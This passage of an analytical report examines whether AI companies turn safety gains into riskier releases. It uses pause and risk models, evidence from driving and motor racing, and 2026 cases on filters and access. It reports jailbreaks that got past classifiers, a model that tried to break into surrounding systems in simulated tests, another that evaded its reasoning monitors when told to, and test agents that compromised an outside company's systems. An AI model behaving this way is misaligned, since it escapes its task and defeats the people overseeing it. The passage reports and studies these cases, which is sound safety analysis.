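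At the start of Gan's main scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002. A one-month pause at that point removes about 0.12 of hazard, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The benefit shrinks as models become more dangerous and less hazard remains. A pause that starts in about month 16 or later of the 18-month takeoff raises the total risk.

Whether a pause helps also depends on what the company does during it. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, a pause helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns more slowly, and a pause helps only until month 14.8. If it learns nothing, m is zero and a pause at any time only adds exposure.

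Gan tests a 12-month pause in which a company moves computing power from capability to safety research. Pausing at the start of takeoff cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting later does no better, even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end. Waiting until about month nine is better only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes useless for later models. Waiting then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

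### Faster growth and long-run survival

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider a much longer period and argue that faster technological progress usually makes existential catastrophe less likely. They use the term to mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

In their first model, all the danger is state hazard, and it depends only on the level of technology. Civilisation passes through each level once, so doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and the hazard that accumulates there. A catastrophe is certain at any speed unless the hazard falls towards zero, in which case faster progress brings safety sooner. Stopping permanently at any level that carries some danger eventually leads to a catastrophe with certainty.

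They expect the hazard to fall because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. In their second model, a planner at first accepts all risky technologies, then restricts them more and more as extra consumption becomes less valuable and the future more valuable. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. Survival is possible in this model only if extra consumption loses its value fast enough (γ above 1 in Jones's model).

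The benefit of moderate acceleration can be small. In one example, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

#### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally. In the paper's counterexample, dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival drops to zero. An AI company that converts a safety gain into speed may be closer to this counterexample, since it doesn't speed up law, biosecurity or other companies' safety research to the same extent.

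This also explains much of the difference from Gan's results. In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge grows with each month of research, so delay leaves more time to learn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model instead assumes that safety improves as technology advances, so delaying the technology also delays the safety gains. If AI systems come to do most safety research, the effect of delay could fall between these two cases.

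The second model also assumes that policy balances safety against consumption correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that severe policy failures could reverse their conclusion, and cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal.

The conclusion is weaker for step hazard, which they call transition risk. If twice as much development per year creates exactly twice the yearly hazard, speed has no effect on the total risk. If it creates four times the hazard, for example because people can't supervise so many experiments at once, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. A good policy response can make acceleration safer, especially if one precaution covers many experiments. Their example is testing wastewater for new pathogens, which protects against every biological experiment under way.

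A 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), it adds that the safest rate can be limited when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but remains positive as long as existing technology poses any risk.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers whether superintelligence should arrive sooner so that it can protect people from other dangerous inventions, such as those in synthetic biology. It points out that governments could instead slow the other inventions, so that superintelligence still comes first and there is more time for AI safety research.

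### Releases that share the same flaws

The risks from a company's successive models are correlated. The company reuses its training methods, data and safety tests, so a flaw in one model is likely to appear in the next.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's methods contain a flaw that gives every release a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that there is no risk without the flaw. The first release carries a 1% risk, and the total risk is 9% over 20 releases and 10% over 40. If each release instead carried an independent 1% risk, the totals would be 18% and 33%. The shared flaw produces a lower total because the risk can't exceed the 10% chance that the flaw exists, however many releases there are.

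Each safe release also provides some evidence that the flaw is absent. After 20 safe releases, the chance that it exists drops to 1.3%, and the next release carries a risk of 0.13%. A company with a 1% limit could then build something more dangerous without exceeding that limit. A good safety record can therefore lead to an offset, just as a reassuring test can.

If the company recalculates the risk after each safe release and always uses its full 1% allowance, the total risk over 20 releases is again 18%. This is true even when releases share flaws, because the chance of surviving all 20 is the product of the chances of surviving each one, given that the company survived the earlier ones.

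A safe record is also weaker evidence about some flaws than others. If a flaw becomes dangerous only when models are capable enough to escape their monitors, 20 safe releases of weaker models are almost no evidence that a stronger model is safe. Risk estimates for different releases can also share the same error. Suppose a faulty test puts the risk of every release at 1% when the true risk, given survival so far, is 5%. The total risk over 20 releases is then 64%. Independent errors would partly cancel out over many releases, but a shared error shifts every estimate in the same direction.

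### Accidents per flight and accidents per year

Aviation uses safety rates that don't depend on how much people fly. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the US aviation regulator limits the chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" to one in a billion per flight-hour. If failures occurred at exactly this rate, airlines flying 100 million hours a year would expect one every ten years. If they flew ten times as much, they would expect one a year, although each hour would be as safe as before. Even if the accident rate per flight halved, the yearly number of accidents would rise by half if the number of flights tripled.

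A passenger who takes the same number of flights would still be safer in the second case, since the extra accidents come from extra flights. But an AI catastrophe could kill people who never use the technology. Each person's risk then depends on the total risk from all companies' releases, which rises if the number of releases grows faster than the risk per release falls.

### What a fixed target has to specify

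The claim that a company keeps its risk constant can be tested only if it specifies the period over which risk is measured. Suppose a company makes four releases a year, each with a 1% risk. Its total risk is 3.9% over one year and 18% over five. Suppose a safety technique then halves the risk of each release.

| Fixed target | How the company can use the safety gain | Total risk over five years |
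|---|---|---|
| 1% per release | Build stronger models and release as many as it likes | 18% with four releases a year, 33% with eight |
| 3.9% per year | Release four stronger models a year, or eight of the old capability | 18% |
| 18% over five years | Do either, or take more risk in some years than in others | 18% |

If the company made eight releases a year at 1% each, it would still meet a per-release target but would exceed a yearly one. The yearly and total targets differ when the period gets longer. Over ten years, a company that ran a 3.9% risk each year would reach a total risk of 33%, while one that kept the total at 18% would have to cut its yearly risk to 2%.

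A per-release risk target also has to specify how long the model will be in use. A model with a 0.1% risk for each month it is in use carries a total risk of about 1% over ten months and 6% over five years. The target must also define what counts as a release, or a company could split one advance with a 10% risk into ten updates with a risk of about 1% each.

The total risk a target allows also depends on whether it covers one company or all of them. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit of 1% a month for each company, alongside a total of around 40% for three companies over the whole takeoff. If all three used the full 1% every month for 18 months, the total would be 42%. If pacing extended the takeoff to 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be 60%. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the maximum for any single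 month above the average.

Keeping the total risk modest over a very long period requires an extremely low yearly risk. For a total of 10% over 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to average about 0.01%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people often overstate the value of reducing existential risk, partly because they focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period.

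## Whether people hold risk constant: driving, motor racing and flying

The psychologist Gerald Wilde thought that drivers keep their risk constant, as a company with a fixed risk tolerance would. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population aims for. In his theory, drivers take more risk when they feel safer than their target and less when they feel less safe. A better road or car therefore lowers the accident rate only until drivers adjust. To lower it permanently, a government would have to change how much risk people want to take.

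Wilde found support in countries that switched from driving on the left to the right. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate with two critics, Robertson and Pless, he argues that drivers were more cautious at first and relaxed once they saw that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. After Sweden switched in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, and deaths were back at their old level after two years, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Drivers evidently respond to how dangerous a road seems, but they would have done the same if they had no target level of risk and simply weighed danger against delay.

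### Peltzman and the car safety rules of the 1960s

The economist Sam Peltzman made a weaker claim in 1975. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government had made several car safety features compulsory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman assessed the rules' effect by relating published death figures to economic and other trends. He was most confident that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He concluded that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars had offset the benefit to the people inside.

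Peltzman's explanation doesn't require drivers to have a fixed target level of risk. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he reasoned that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, which encouraged them to take more risks. This reasoning doesn't imply that the added risk-taking would cancel out the whole safety gain. He found a full offset in his data, but other data could show a smaller one.

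Critics attacked the data and the method. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited research that had found that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. A study of national trends also has to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. If that estimate is 10% too low, a real 10% fall in the death rate will not show up in the results.

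### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

A trial in Germany avoided this problem by comparing drivers in the same city at the same time. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes, and collected data on accidents from 1981 to 1983. These brakes, which had done well in tests but were not yet common, stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Wilde's theory predicted no lasting benefit, because better brakes don't change how much risk a driver will accept.

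The two groups had different types of crashes but no overall difference in crash rate. Data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes from 1985 and 1986 suggested that drivers compensated in six ways, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do.

This is some of the best evidence for a full offset, but a trial needs many crashes to tell a full offset from a partial one. It would need about 1,500 crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in crash rates. American crash records, which cover far more cars, show that anti-lock brakes cut non-fatal crashes by about 6%. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. So drivers seem to have kept part of the benefit, though it's unclear from these figures alone whether riskier driving caused the extra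 run-off-road crashes.

Laboratory work has also produced evidence for Wilde. Hoyes et al. found in *Risk homeostasis theory* that people in a driving simulator overcompensated for a change in danger on specific driving behaviours. But nobody can be hurt in a simulator, so the participants weren't trading speed against their own safety.

### Seat-belt laws

If wearing seat belts makes drivers careless, pedestrian deaths could rise, because belts don't protect pedestrians. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used this reasoning to look for risk compensation in all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Every state except New Hampshire passed a belt law in this period, at different times, so the researchers could separate the effect of the laws from national trends such as safer cars.

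Traffic deaths per mile driven fell over the period. The national totals would have been misleading because they stayed at roughly 40,000 a year, as though Americans were aiming for a fixed number of deaths.

The effect of belt use was also hard to measure without the laws, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Some earlier studies had found that higher belt use went with more deaths, and Cohen and Einav found the same pattern in a simple comparison between states. The pattern reversed when they followed each state over time and looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. By this estimate, each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year, and deaths among people outside cars did not change significantly.

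Cohen and Einav estimate that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government estimated. If careless driving explained the whole difference, it would cancel 46% to 73% of the benefit the government expected. However, careless drivers would probably have killed more pedestrians too. People who buckle up only because of a law may also differ from those who already wore belts.

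Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. They found that laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among car occupants by 5 to 9%. Weaker laws, which let police fine only drivers they have stopped for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. Most of the analyses again showed no increase in deaths outside cars. The main exception was among the four that gave more weight to states with larger populations. Three of these showed more deaths outside cars in states that had moved from the weaker type of law to the stronger one.

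A full offset would be easy to see in the death counts. In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and 5,000 outside them. If a law cut deaths inside vehicles by 5 to 9%, deaths outside them would have to rise by 35 to 63% to cancel the gain.

The timing also counts against Wilde's theory. If drivers gradually adjusted to feeling safer, the benefit of a law should fade. In one of Anderson and colleagues' analyses, the strong laws reduced occupant deaths by about 4% in the first year, which could have been chance, and by 8% after four or more years.

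Some drivers take more risks when they wear seat belts. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment on real roads with people who habitually refused to wear belts. When they buckled up at the experimenter's request, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. But when researchers observed traffic in Newfoundland before and after its belt law, with Nova Scotia for comparison, they found no such change in speeds or following distances. The Dutch drivers had only just put on a belt they disliked, and the effect may weaken once drivers stop noticing the belt.

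### Racing drivers

Racing drivers have a much stronger reason than ordinary drivers to take more risks when their cars become safer, and their behaviour is easier to study. Sobel told Insurance Journal (2007) that in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, researchers could follow the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used races from 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Accidents became more common, but injuries still fell.

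If 2% more reckless driving means 2% more crashes, and each crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra recklessness offsets about 18% of the safety gain. A later analysis of 662 races between 1994 and 2013 put the increase in recklessness as high as 3.8%, which gives an offset of up to 34%.

The extra crashes also endangered other people. NASCAR made head-and-neck restraints compulsory in 2001, according to its *A legacy of safety*, to prevent skull fractures that occur when the belts stop the driver's body but the head keeps moving. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) compared races before and after a major safety rule of this kind. They found more accidents on the track after the rule and a greater risk to spectators and pit crews, whom it did not protect.

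The drivers themselves were much safer. According to ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR*, there were about 3,000 crashes over five years without a death in competition. At the American highway rate of five deaths per 1,000 crashes, 15 people would have died.

Formula One drivers may have offset the whole benefit of safety changes made between 1963 and 1973. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that these changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying if they crashed.

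### When the offset is large

| Setting | Response to the safety gain | Approximate offset |
|---|---|---|
| American seat-belt laws | No clear rise in deaths outside cars | Small, if any |
| NASCAR, 1972–93 | 2% more reckless driving for cars 10% safer | 18% |
| NASCAR, 1994–2013 | Up to 3.8% more reckless driving for cars 10% safer | Up to 34% |
| Munich taxis | No overall difference in crash rates | Up to 100% |
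| Formula One, 1963–73 | Driver casualties unchanged | 100% |

The rows measure different things, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But they are hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory, which predicts 100% in every row. Evans reviewed a wide variety of accident data and found all of it incompatible with risk homeostasis. He concluded that people can cancel a safety benefit completely but don't often do so.

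People do sometimes compensate for changes in risk. Trammell repeats a well-known thought experiment in which a government bans seat belts and fits every steering wheel with a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Drivers would obviously be more careful.

Hedlund's conditions explain much of the variation. Going slightly faster may win a racing driver the race, but it saves a commuter only a minute. Trammell describes this difference in terms of restraint, with fear holding a racing driver further below the most useful speed than a commuter. Drivers can feel better brakes working every time they press the pedal, so a taxi driver can learn how late it is possible to brake, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until there is a crash. All these drivers can change their behaviour immediately, without anybody's permission.

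People in the same situation also respond differently. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* reviews one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which they made men, but not women, ride faster.

### Why airlines kept their safety gains

Commercial flying meets few of these conditions. Airlines have little motive for recklessness, and their pilots can't easily offset a safety gain by taking more risk, because they fly set routes under rules that someone else enforces. The US limit on catastrophic failures per flight-hour also prevents manufacturers from trading all of a safety gain for a cheaper or faster aircraft.

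This evidence is weaker than the taxi trial in one respect, because no group of airlines went without the improvements. If better aircraft made crews slightly less careful, the crash rate would still have fallen, but by less than it otherwise would have.

Safety can also leave pilots with little experience of what goes wrong. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane Normal Operations* notes that accidents are so unlikely that a pilot may expect no bad outcome from taking a risk and see nothing wrong with it.

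### From drivers to a company board

The board of a frontier developer is more like a racing team than a commuter, because a slight lead over a rival can be worth a great deal. This suggests that developers would offset more of a safety gain by taking extra risk than drivers did after seat-belt laws.

A board also decides more deliberately than a driver, who adjusts to better brakes by feel, often without noticing, and may use up only part of the safety gain. A company with a written estimate of its risk can work out how much more capability its limit allows and use all of it. This too points towards a larger offset, though a slower one if the company has to train a new model first.

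The lack of feedback makes it harder to predict what a board will do. Swedish drivers needed only weeks to discover that they had been too cautious, but an AI company can't learn its level of risk this way. Even at a 5% risk per release, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of getting through 20 releases without a catastrophe. A board therefore can't rely on an uneventful record to stay close to its target, and the actual risk could drift well above or below the level it intends.

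Risk tolerance seems more likely to drift upward. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* explains that young drivers who take risks without crashing or being fined may wrongly learn that the behaviour is acceptable. An AI developer's board could learn the same lesson from a series of safe releases. The developer would then take more risk even if safety research had made no progress, and an observer could mistake the increase for risk compensation.

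Like spectators at a NASCAR race, most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are exposed to risks that others choose to take. If developers offset safety gains by taking more risk, that offset does more harm to the public as a result. It isn't necessarily larger, though, because a company that gives little weight to outsiders has less caution to relax.

Road statistics also average over millions of people. An offset of 20% could mean that every driver uses up a fifth of the safety gain, or that one driver in five uses up all of it while the rest change nothing. Total road deaths could be the same either way, but with only a few frontier developers, the one that responds most strongly could determine the danger to everybody.

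## Safety techniques that made AI products possible to release

Researchers can judge how drivers use a safety gain by counting crashes. They can't do the same for AI companies, because there hasn't been an AI catastrophe to count. But companies announce what they release and when, and often explain why, so an outsider can look for products that a company held back until a safety technique was ready.

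### How RLHF made language models easier to use

When OpenAI offered GPT-3 to software developers in 2020, the model had only learned to continue passages of text. Someone who typed a question might get an answer, or a list of similar questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such a model into an assistant in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Researchers call this step supervised fine-tuning.
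2. The model writes several answers to each of many new prompts, and people rank them. A separate "reward model" learns to score answers in a way that predicts the rankings.
3. The first model writes more answers, and further training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

The reward model's scores have a precise meaning:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

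An answer that scores one point more than another has a 73% chance of being the preferred one, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. In step 3, training maximises

score − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave after step 1, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Without this penalty, the model could learn strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

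*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

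InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard academic tests, although the team recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into training. Benchmark scores, one of the tests for spillover described earlier, would therefore not have shown most of RLHF's benefit to the product.

OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that 100 million people used it in January, according to a Reuters report quoted in a reader's comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023).

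### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Two months after ChatGPT appeared, he responded to critics who thought this work had done more harm than good by making AI profitable. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it became important. He also expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of AI progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up.

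Christiano thought avoiding RLHF would have gained little useful time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly when they discovered their mistake. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers could study systems that were close to dangerous, so a delay before that point would be worth less.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

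Christiano's main critic in the discussion, Oliver Habryka, thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. By his count, about a year and a half separated the two, and no other company except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had built its own RLHF system. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of additional investment into AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but accepted it as plausible once he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5%.

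They still disagreed about what the money would do:

| Estimate by | Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI. If RLHF deserves at least half the credit, his estimate implies it saved at least four to eight weeks. He worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, since he considered them less careful than the existing AI laboratories. An estimate in weeks leaves out most of the harm from such a race.

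#### What ChatGPT would have been without RLHF

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat format, its easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he cited comparisons of two OpenAI models released in 2022, text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with full RLHF. He saw only a modest difference between them. Other participants pointed out that the two might have been pretrained on different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

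Habryka's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved badly in public soon after its launch in February 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter blamed careless training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not.

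One participant suggested a way to reconcile the two positions. RLHF might add little to a model's best answers but do much more to prevent its worst ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. In that case RLHF did help make release possible, but the obstacle it removed was the risk of embarrassment. OpenAI had already been selling access to its language models for more than two years before it released ChatGPT. These models were too weak to cause a catastrophe with or without RLHF, so there was hardly any catastrophic risk for RLHF to reduce or for a wider release to restore. ChatGPT is good evidence that better-behaved models reach far more users, but little evidence of how much catastrophic risk OpenAI would accept.

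### Filters against misuse

With later models, companies worried that people would use them to build weapons or break into computers. The filters on requests and answers discussed earlier are usually misuse classifiers, smaller AI systems that estimate how likely a conversation is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a cut-off, the classifier stops the answer. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic also described a slower check, in which a cheap model scans conversations afterward and passes suspicious ones to a more capable model.

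Because most requests are harmless, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.38% of harmless ones will block 95 harmful requests and about 3,800 harmless ones out of a million.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that got past the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with, and had an AI model turn it into many thousands of training examples for the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less compute because a light filter screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier filter.

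| | 2025 system | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% |
| Additional computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |

Both systems have shown flaws in testing. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early prototype of the first system without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. But that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public test of an improved version, one participant found a universal jailbreak. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the successor and found one serious weakness.

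A better filter can widen access in two ways. First, if a company has a fixed number of chips, cutting the filter's additional computing power from 23.7% to 1% lets the company serve about 22% more customers. Second, a company that was afraid to open a model to the public may now be willing to. When the success rate of attacks falls from 86% to 4.4%, attackers need about 20 times as many attempts to succeed as often as before. But the number of attempts could easily grow more than 20-fold when a company moves from a few dozen vetted partners to millions of users.

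Anthropic had filters of this type ready when it chose stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A year later, it relied on them for a much more dangerous model.

### Claude Mythos, from 50 partners to everyone

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for withholding the model from the public in April 2026. It said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules on catastrophic risk, had not required this decision. It also judged catastrophic risk to be low.

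In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company also said it planned to end the restriction by developing safeguards that block the model's most dangerous outputs. It would try these safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model and eventually offer models in the restricted model's class to all users.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that about 150 organisations would join the roughly 50 partners that already had access. It wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards that a general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

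Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the partners. When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside bug-hunting programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

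Outsiders can't easily tell what changed between 2 June and 9 June. The safeguards were probably almost finished, because Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The earlier statement may have referred to precise safeguards, which block dangerous requests and little else. The company launched with broader ones, and wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Most questions about biology and chemistry temporarily went to the older model.

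#### Withdrawn and restored

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, and Fable returned on 1 July.

In this case, an improved safeguard came before a return to wide access, but the government, not Anthropic, had set the restriction. The improvement may also have reduced the danger only slightly. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models that were already available could find the same software flaws, and the new filter blocked more harmless coding requests. An improved safeguard can therefore restore access by satisfying a regulator, even if it changes the risk little.

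Customers pushed for fewer interruptions. When Anthropic released updated models in September that interrupted users less, one company founder told Axios that his users had been trying to depend less on Claude, partly because of the safety interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). So a developer that can block dangerous requests more precisely has a commercial reason to allow everything else. Anthropic kept access to Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, restricted.

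### OpenAI's models with high cyber capability

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, and introduced safeguards for it on the same day. According to Fortune (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but took precautions anyway, including automated monitoring and special access for trusted users. It isn't clear that OpenAI delayed the model, so it might have released it even without the safeguards.

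*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access OpenAI was offering by May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Security workers who passed identity checks got the same model with fewer refusals. A small group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI expected to widen access as it became better at verifying users, limiting them to approved purposes and spotting misuse. Part of the safety advance here is knowing who the user is, which lets OpenAI widen access without changing the model.

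GPT-6 Astra is the stronger case because OpenAI visibly slowed it down. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest threshold. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after agents running one of its cybersecurity tests compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in that incident.

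On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical but judged that its safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk. It had restarted a large training run four days earlier, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

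Published tests show that some safeguards improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In a simulated test without the usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of cases to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had become harder to monitor. It was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors check, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI responded by monitoring every outside use in which Astra operates software tools, which takes significant computing power.

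These results don't measure total risk. The share of jailbreak requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. If each successful request could now do five times as much damage because Astra is more capable, the danger from such requests would be about the same. OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of the damage, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger fell, stayed the same or rose.

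### What the companies would have done otherwise

The three interruptions in 2026 differ in who imposed them and why:

| Model | What held it back | Time until wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models | Anthropic's own decision, which its written policy did not require | 9 weeks |
| Fable 5, after launch | US export controls | 19 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's requirements for a model at or near Critical | About 4 weeks |

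In each case, the company strengthened its safeguards during the interruption and then widened access. We would expect this if companies convert safety into availability, but the sequence would look much the same if a company had already decided roughly when to launch and finished as much safety work as it could by then. Companies also have a reason to credit their safeguards, since a launch looks more responsible if a safety advance made it possible.

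The effect of each technique on risk depends almost entirely on what the company would have done without it, which is unknown. Suppose a model poses a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if only vetted partners can use it, and a 5% risk if anyone can use it without safeguards. New safeguards cut the risk of a general release by 95%, to 0.25%, and the company then releases the model.

If the company would otherwise have kept the model restricted, the safeguards have raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.25%, an offset of well over 100%. If it would have released the model anyway, they have cut the risk by 95%. When nobody knows which is true, the safeguards lower the expected risk as long as the chance of an unprotected release was above about 3%. For safeguards that remove only half the risk, that chance would have to be above 49%. Strong safeguards therefore lower the expected risk even if the company seems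 very likely to wait, while weak ones do so only if it would probably have released the model anyway.

Anthropic could have released the model partially, with a less precise filter that sent every question touching on cybersecurity to its older model, much as it did at first with biology. The public would then have got the model even without the better filter, which would only have made the answers more useful and perhaps the release earlier. Supervised fine-tuning was a similar alternative to RLHF, and might have produced a cruder chatbot.

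Keeping Mythos restricted might also have become harder. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that happened, the restriction would no longer keep the public's risk near 0.1%, and Anthropic would be giving up customers for a much smaller gain in safety.

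## What companies' written safety policies say about acceptable risk

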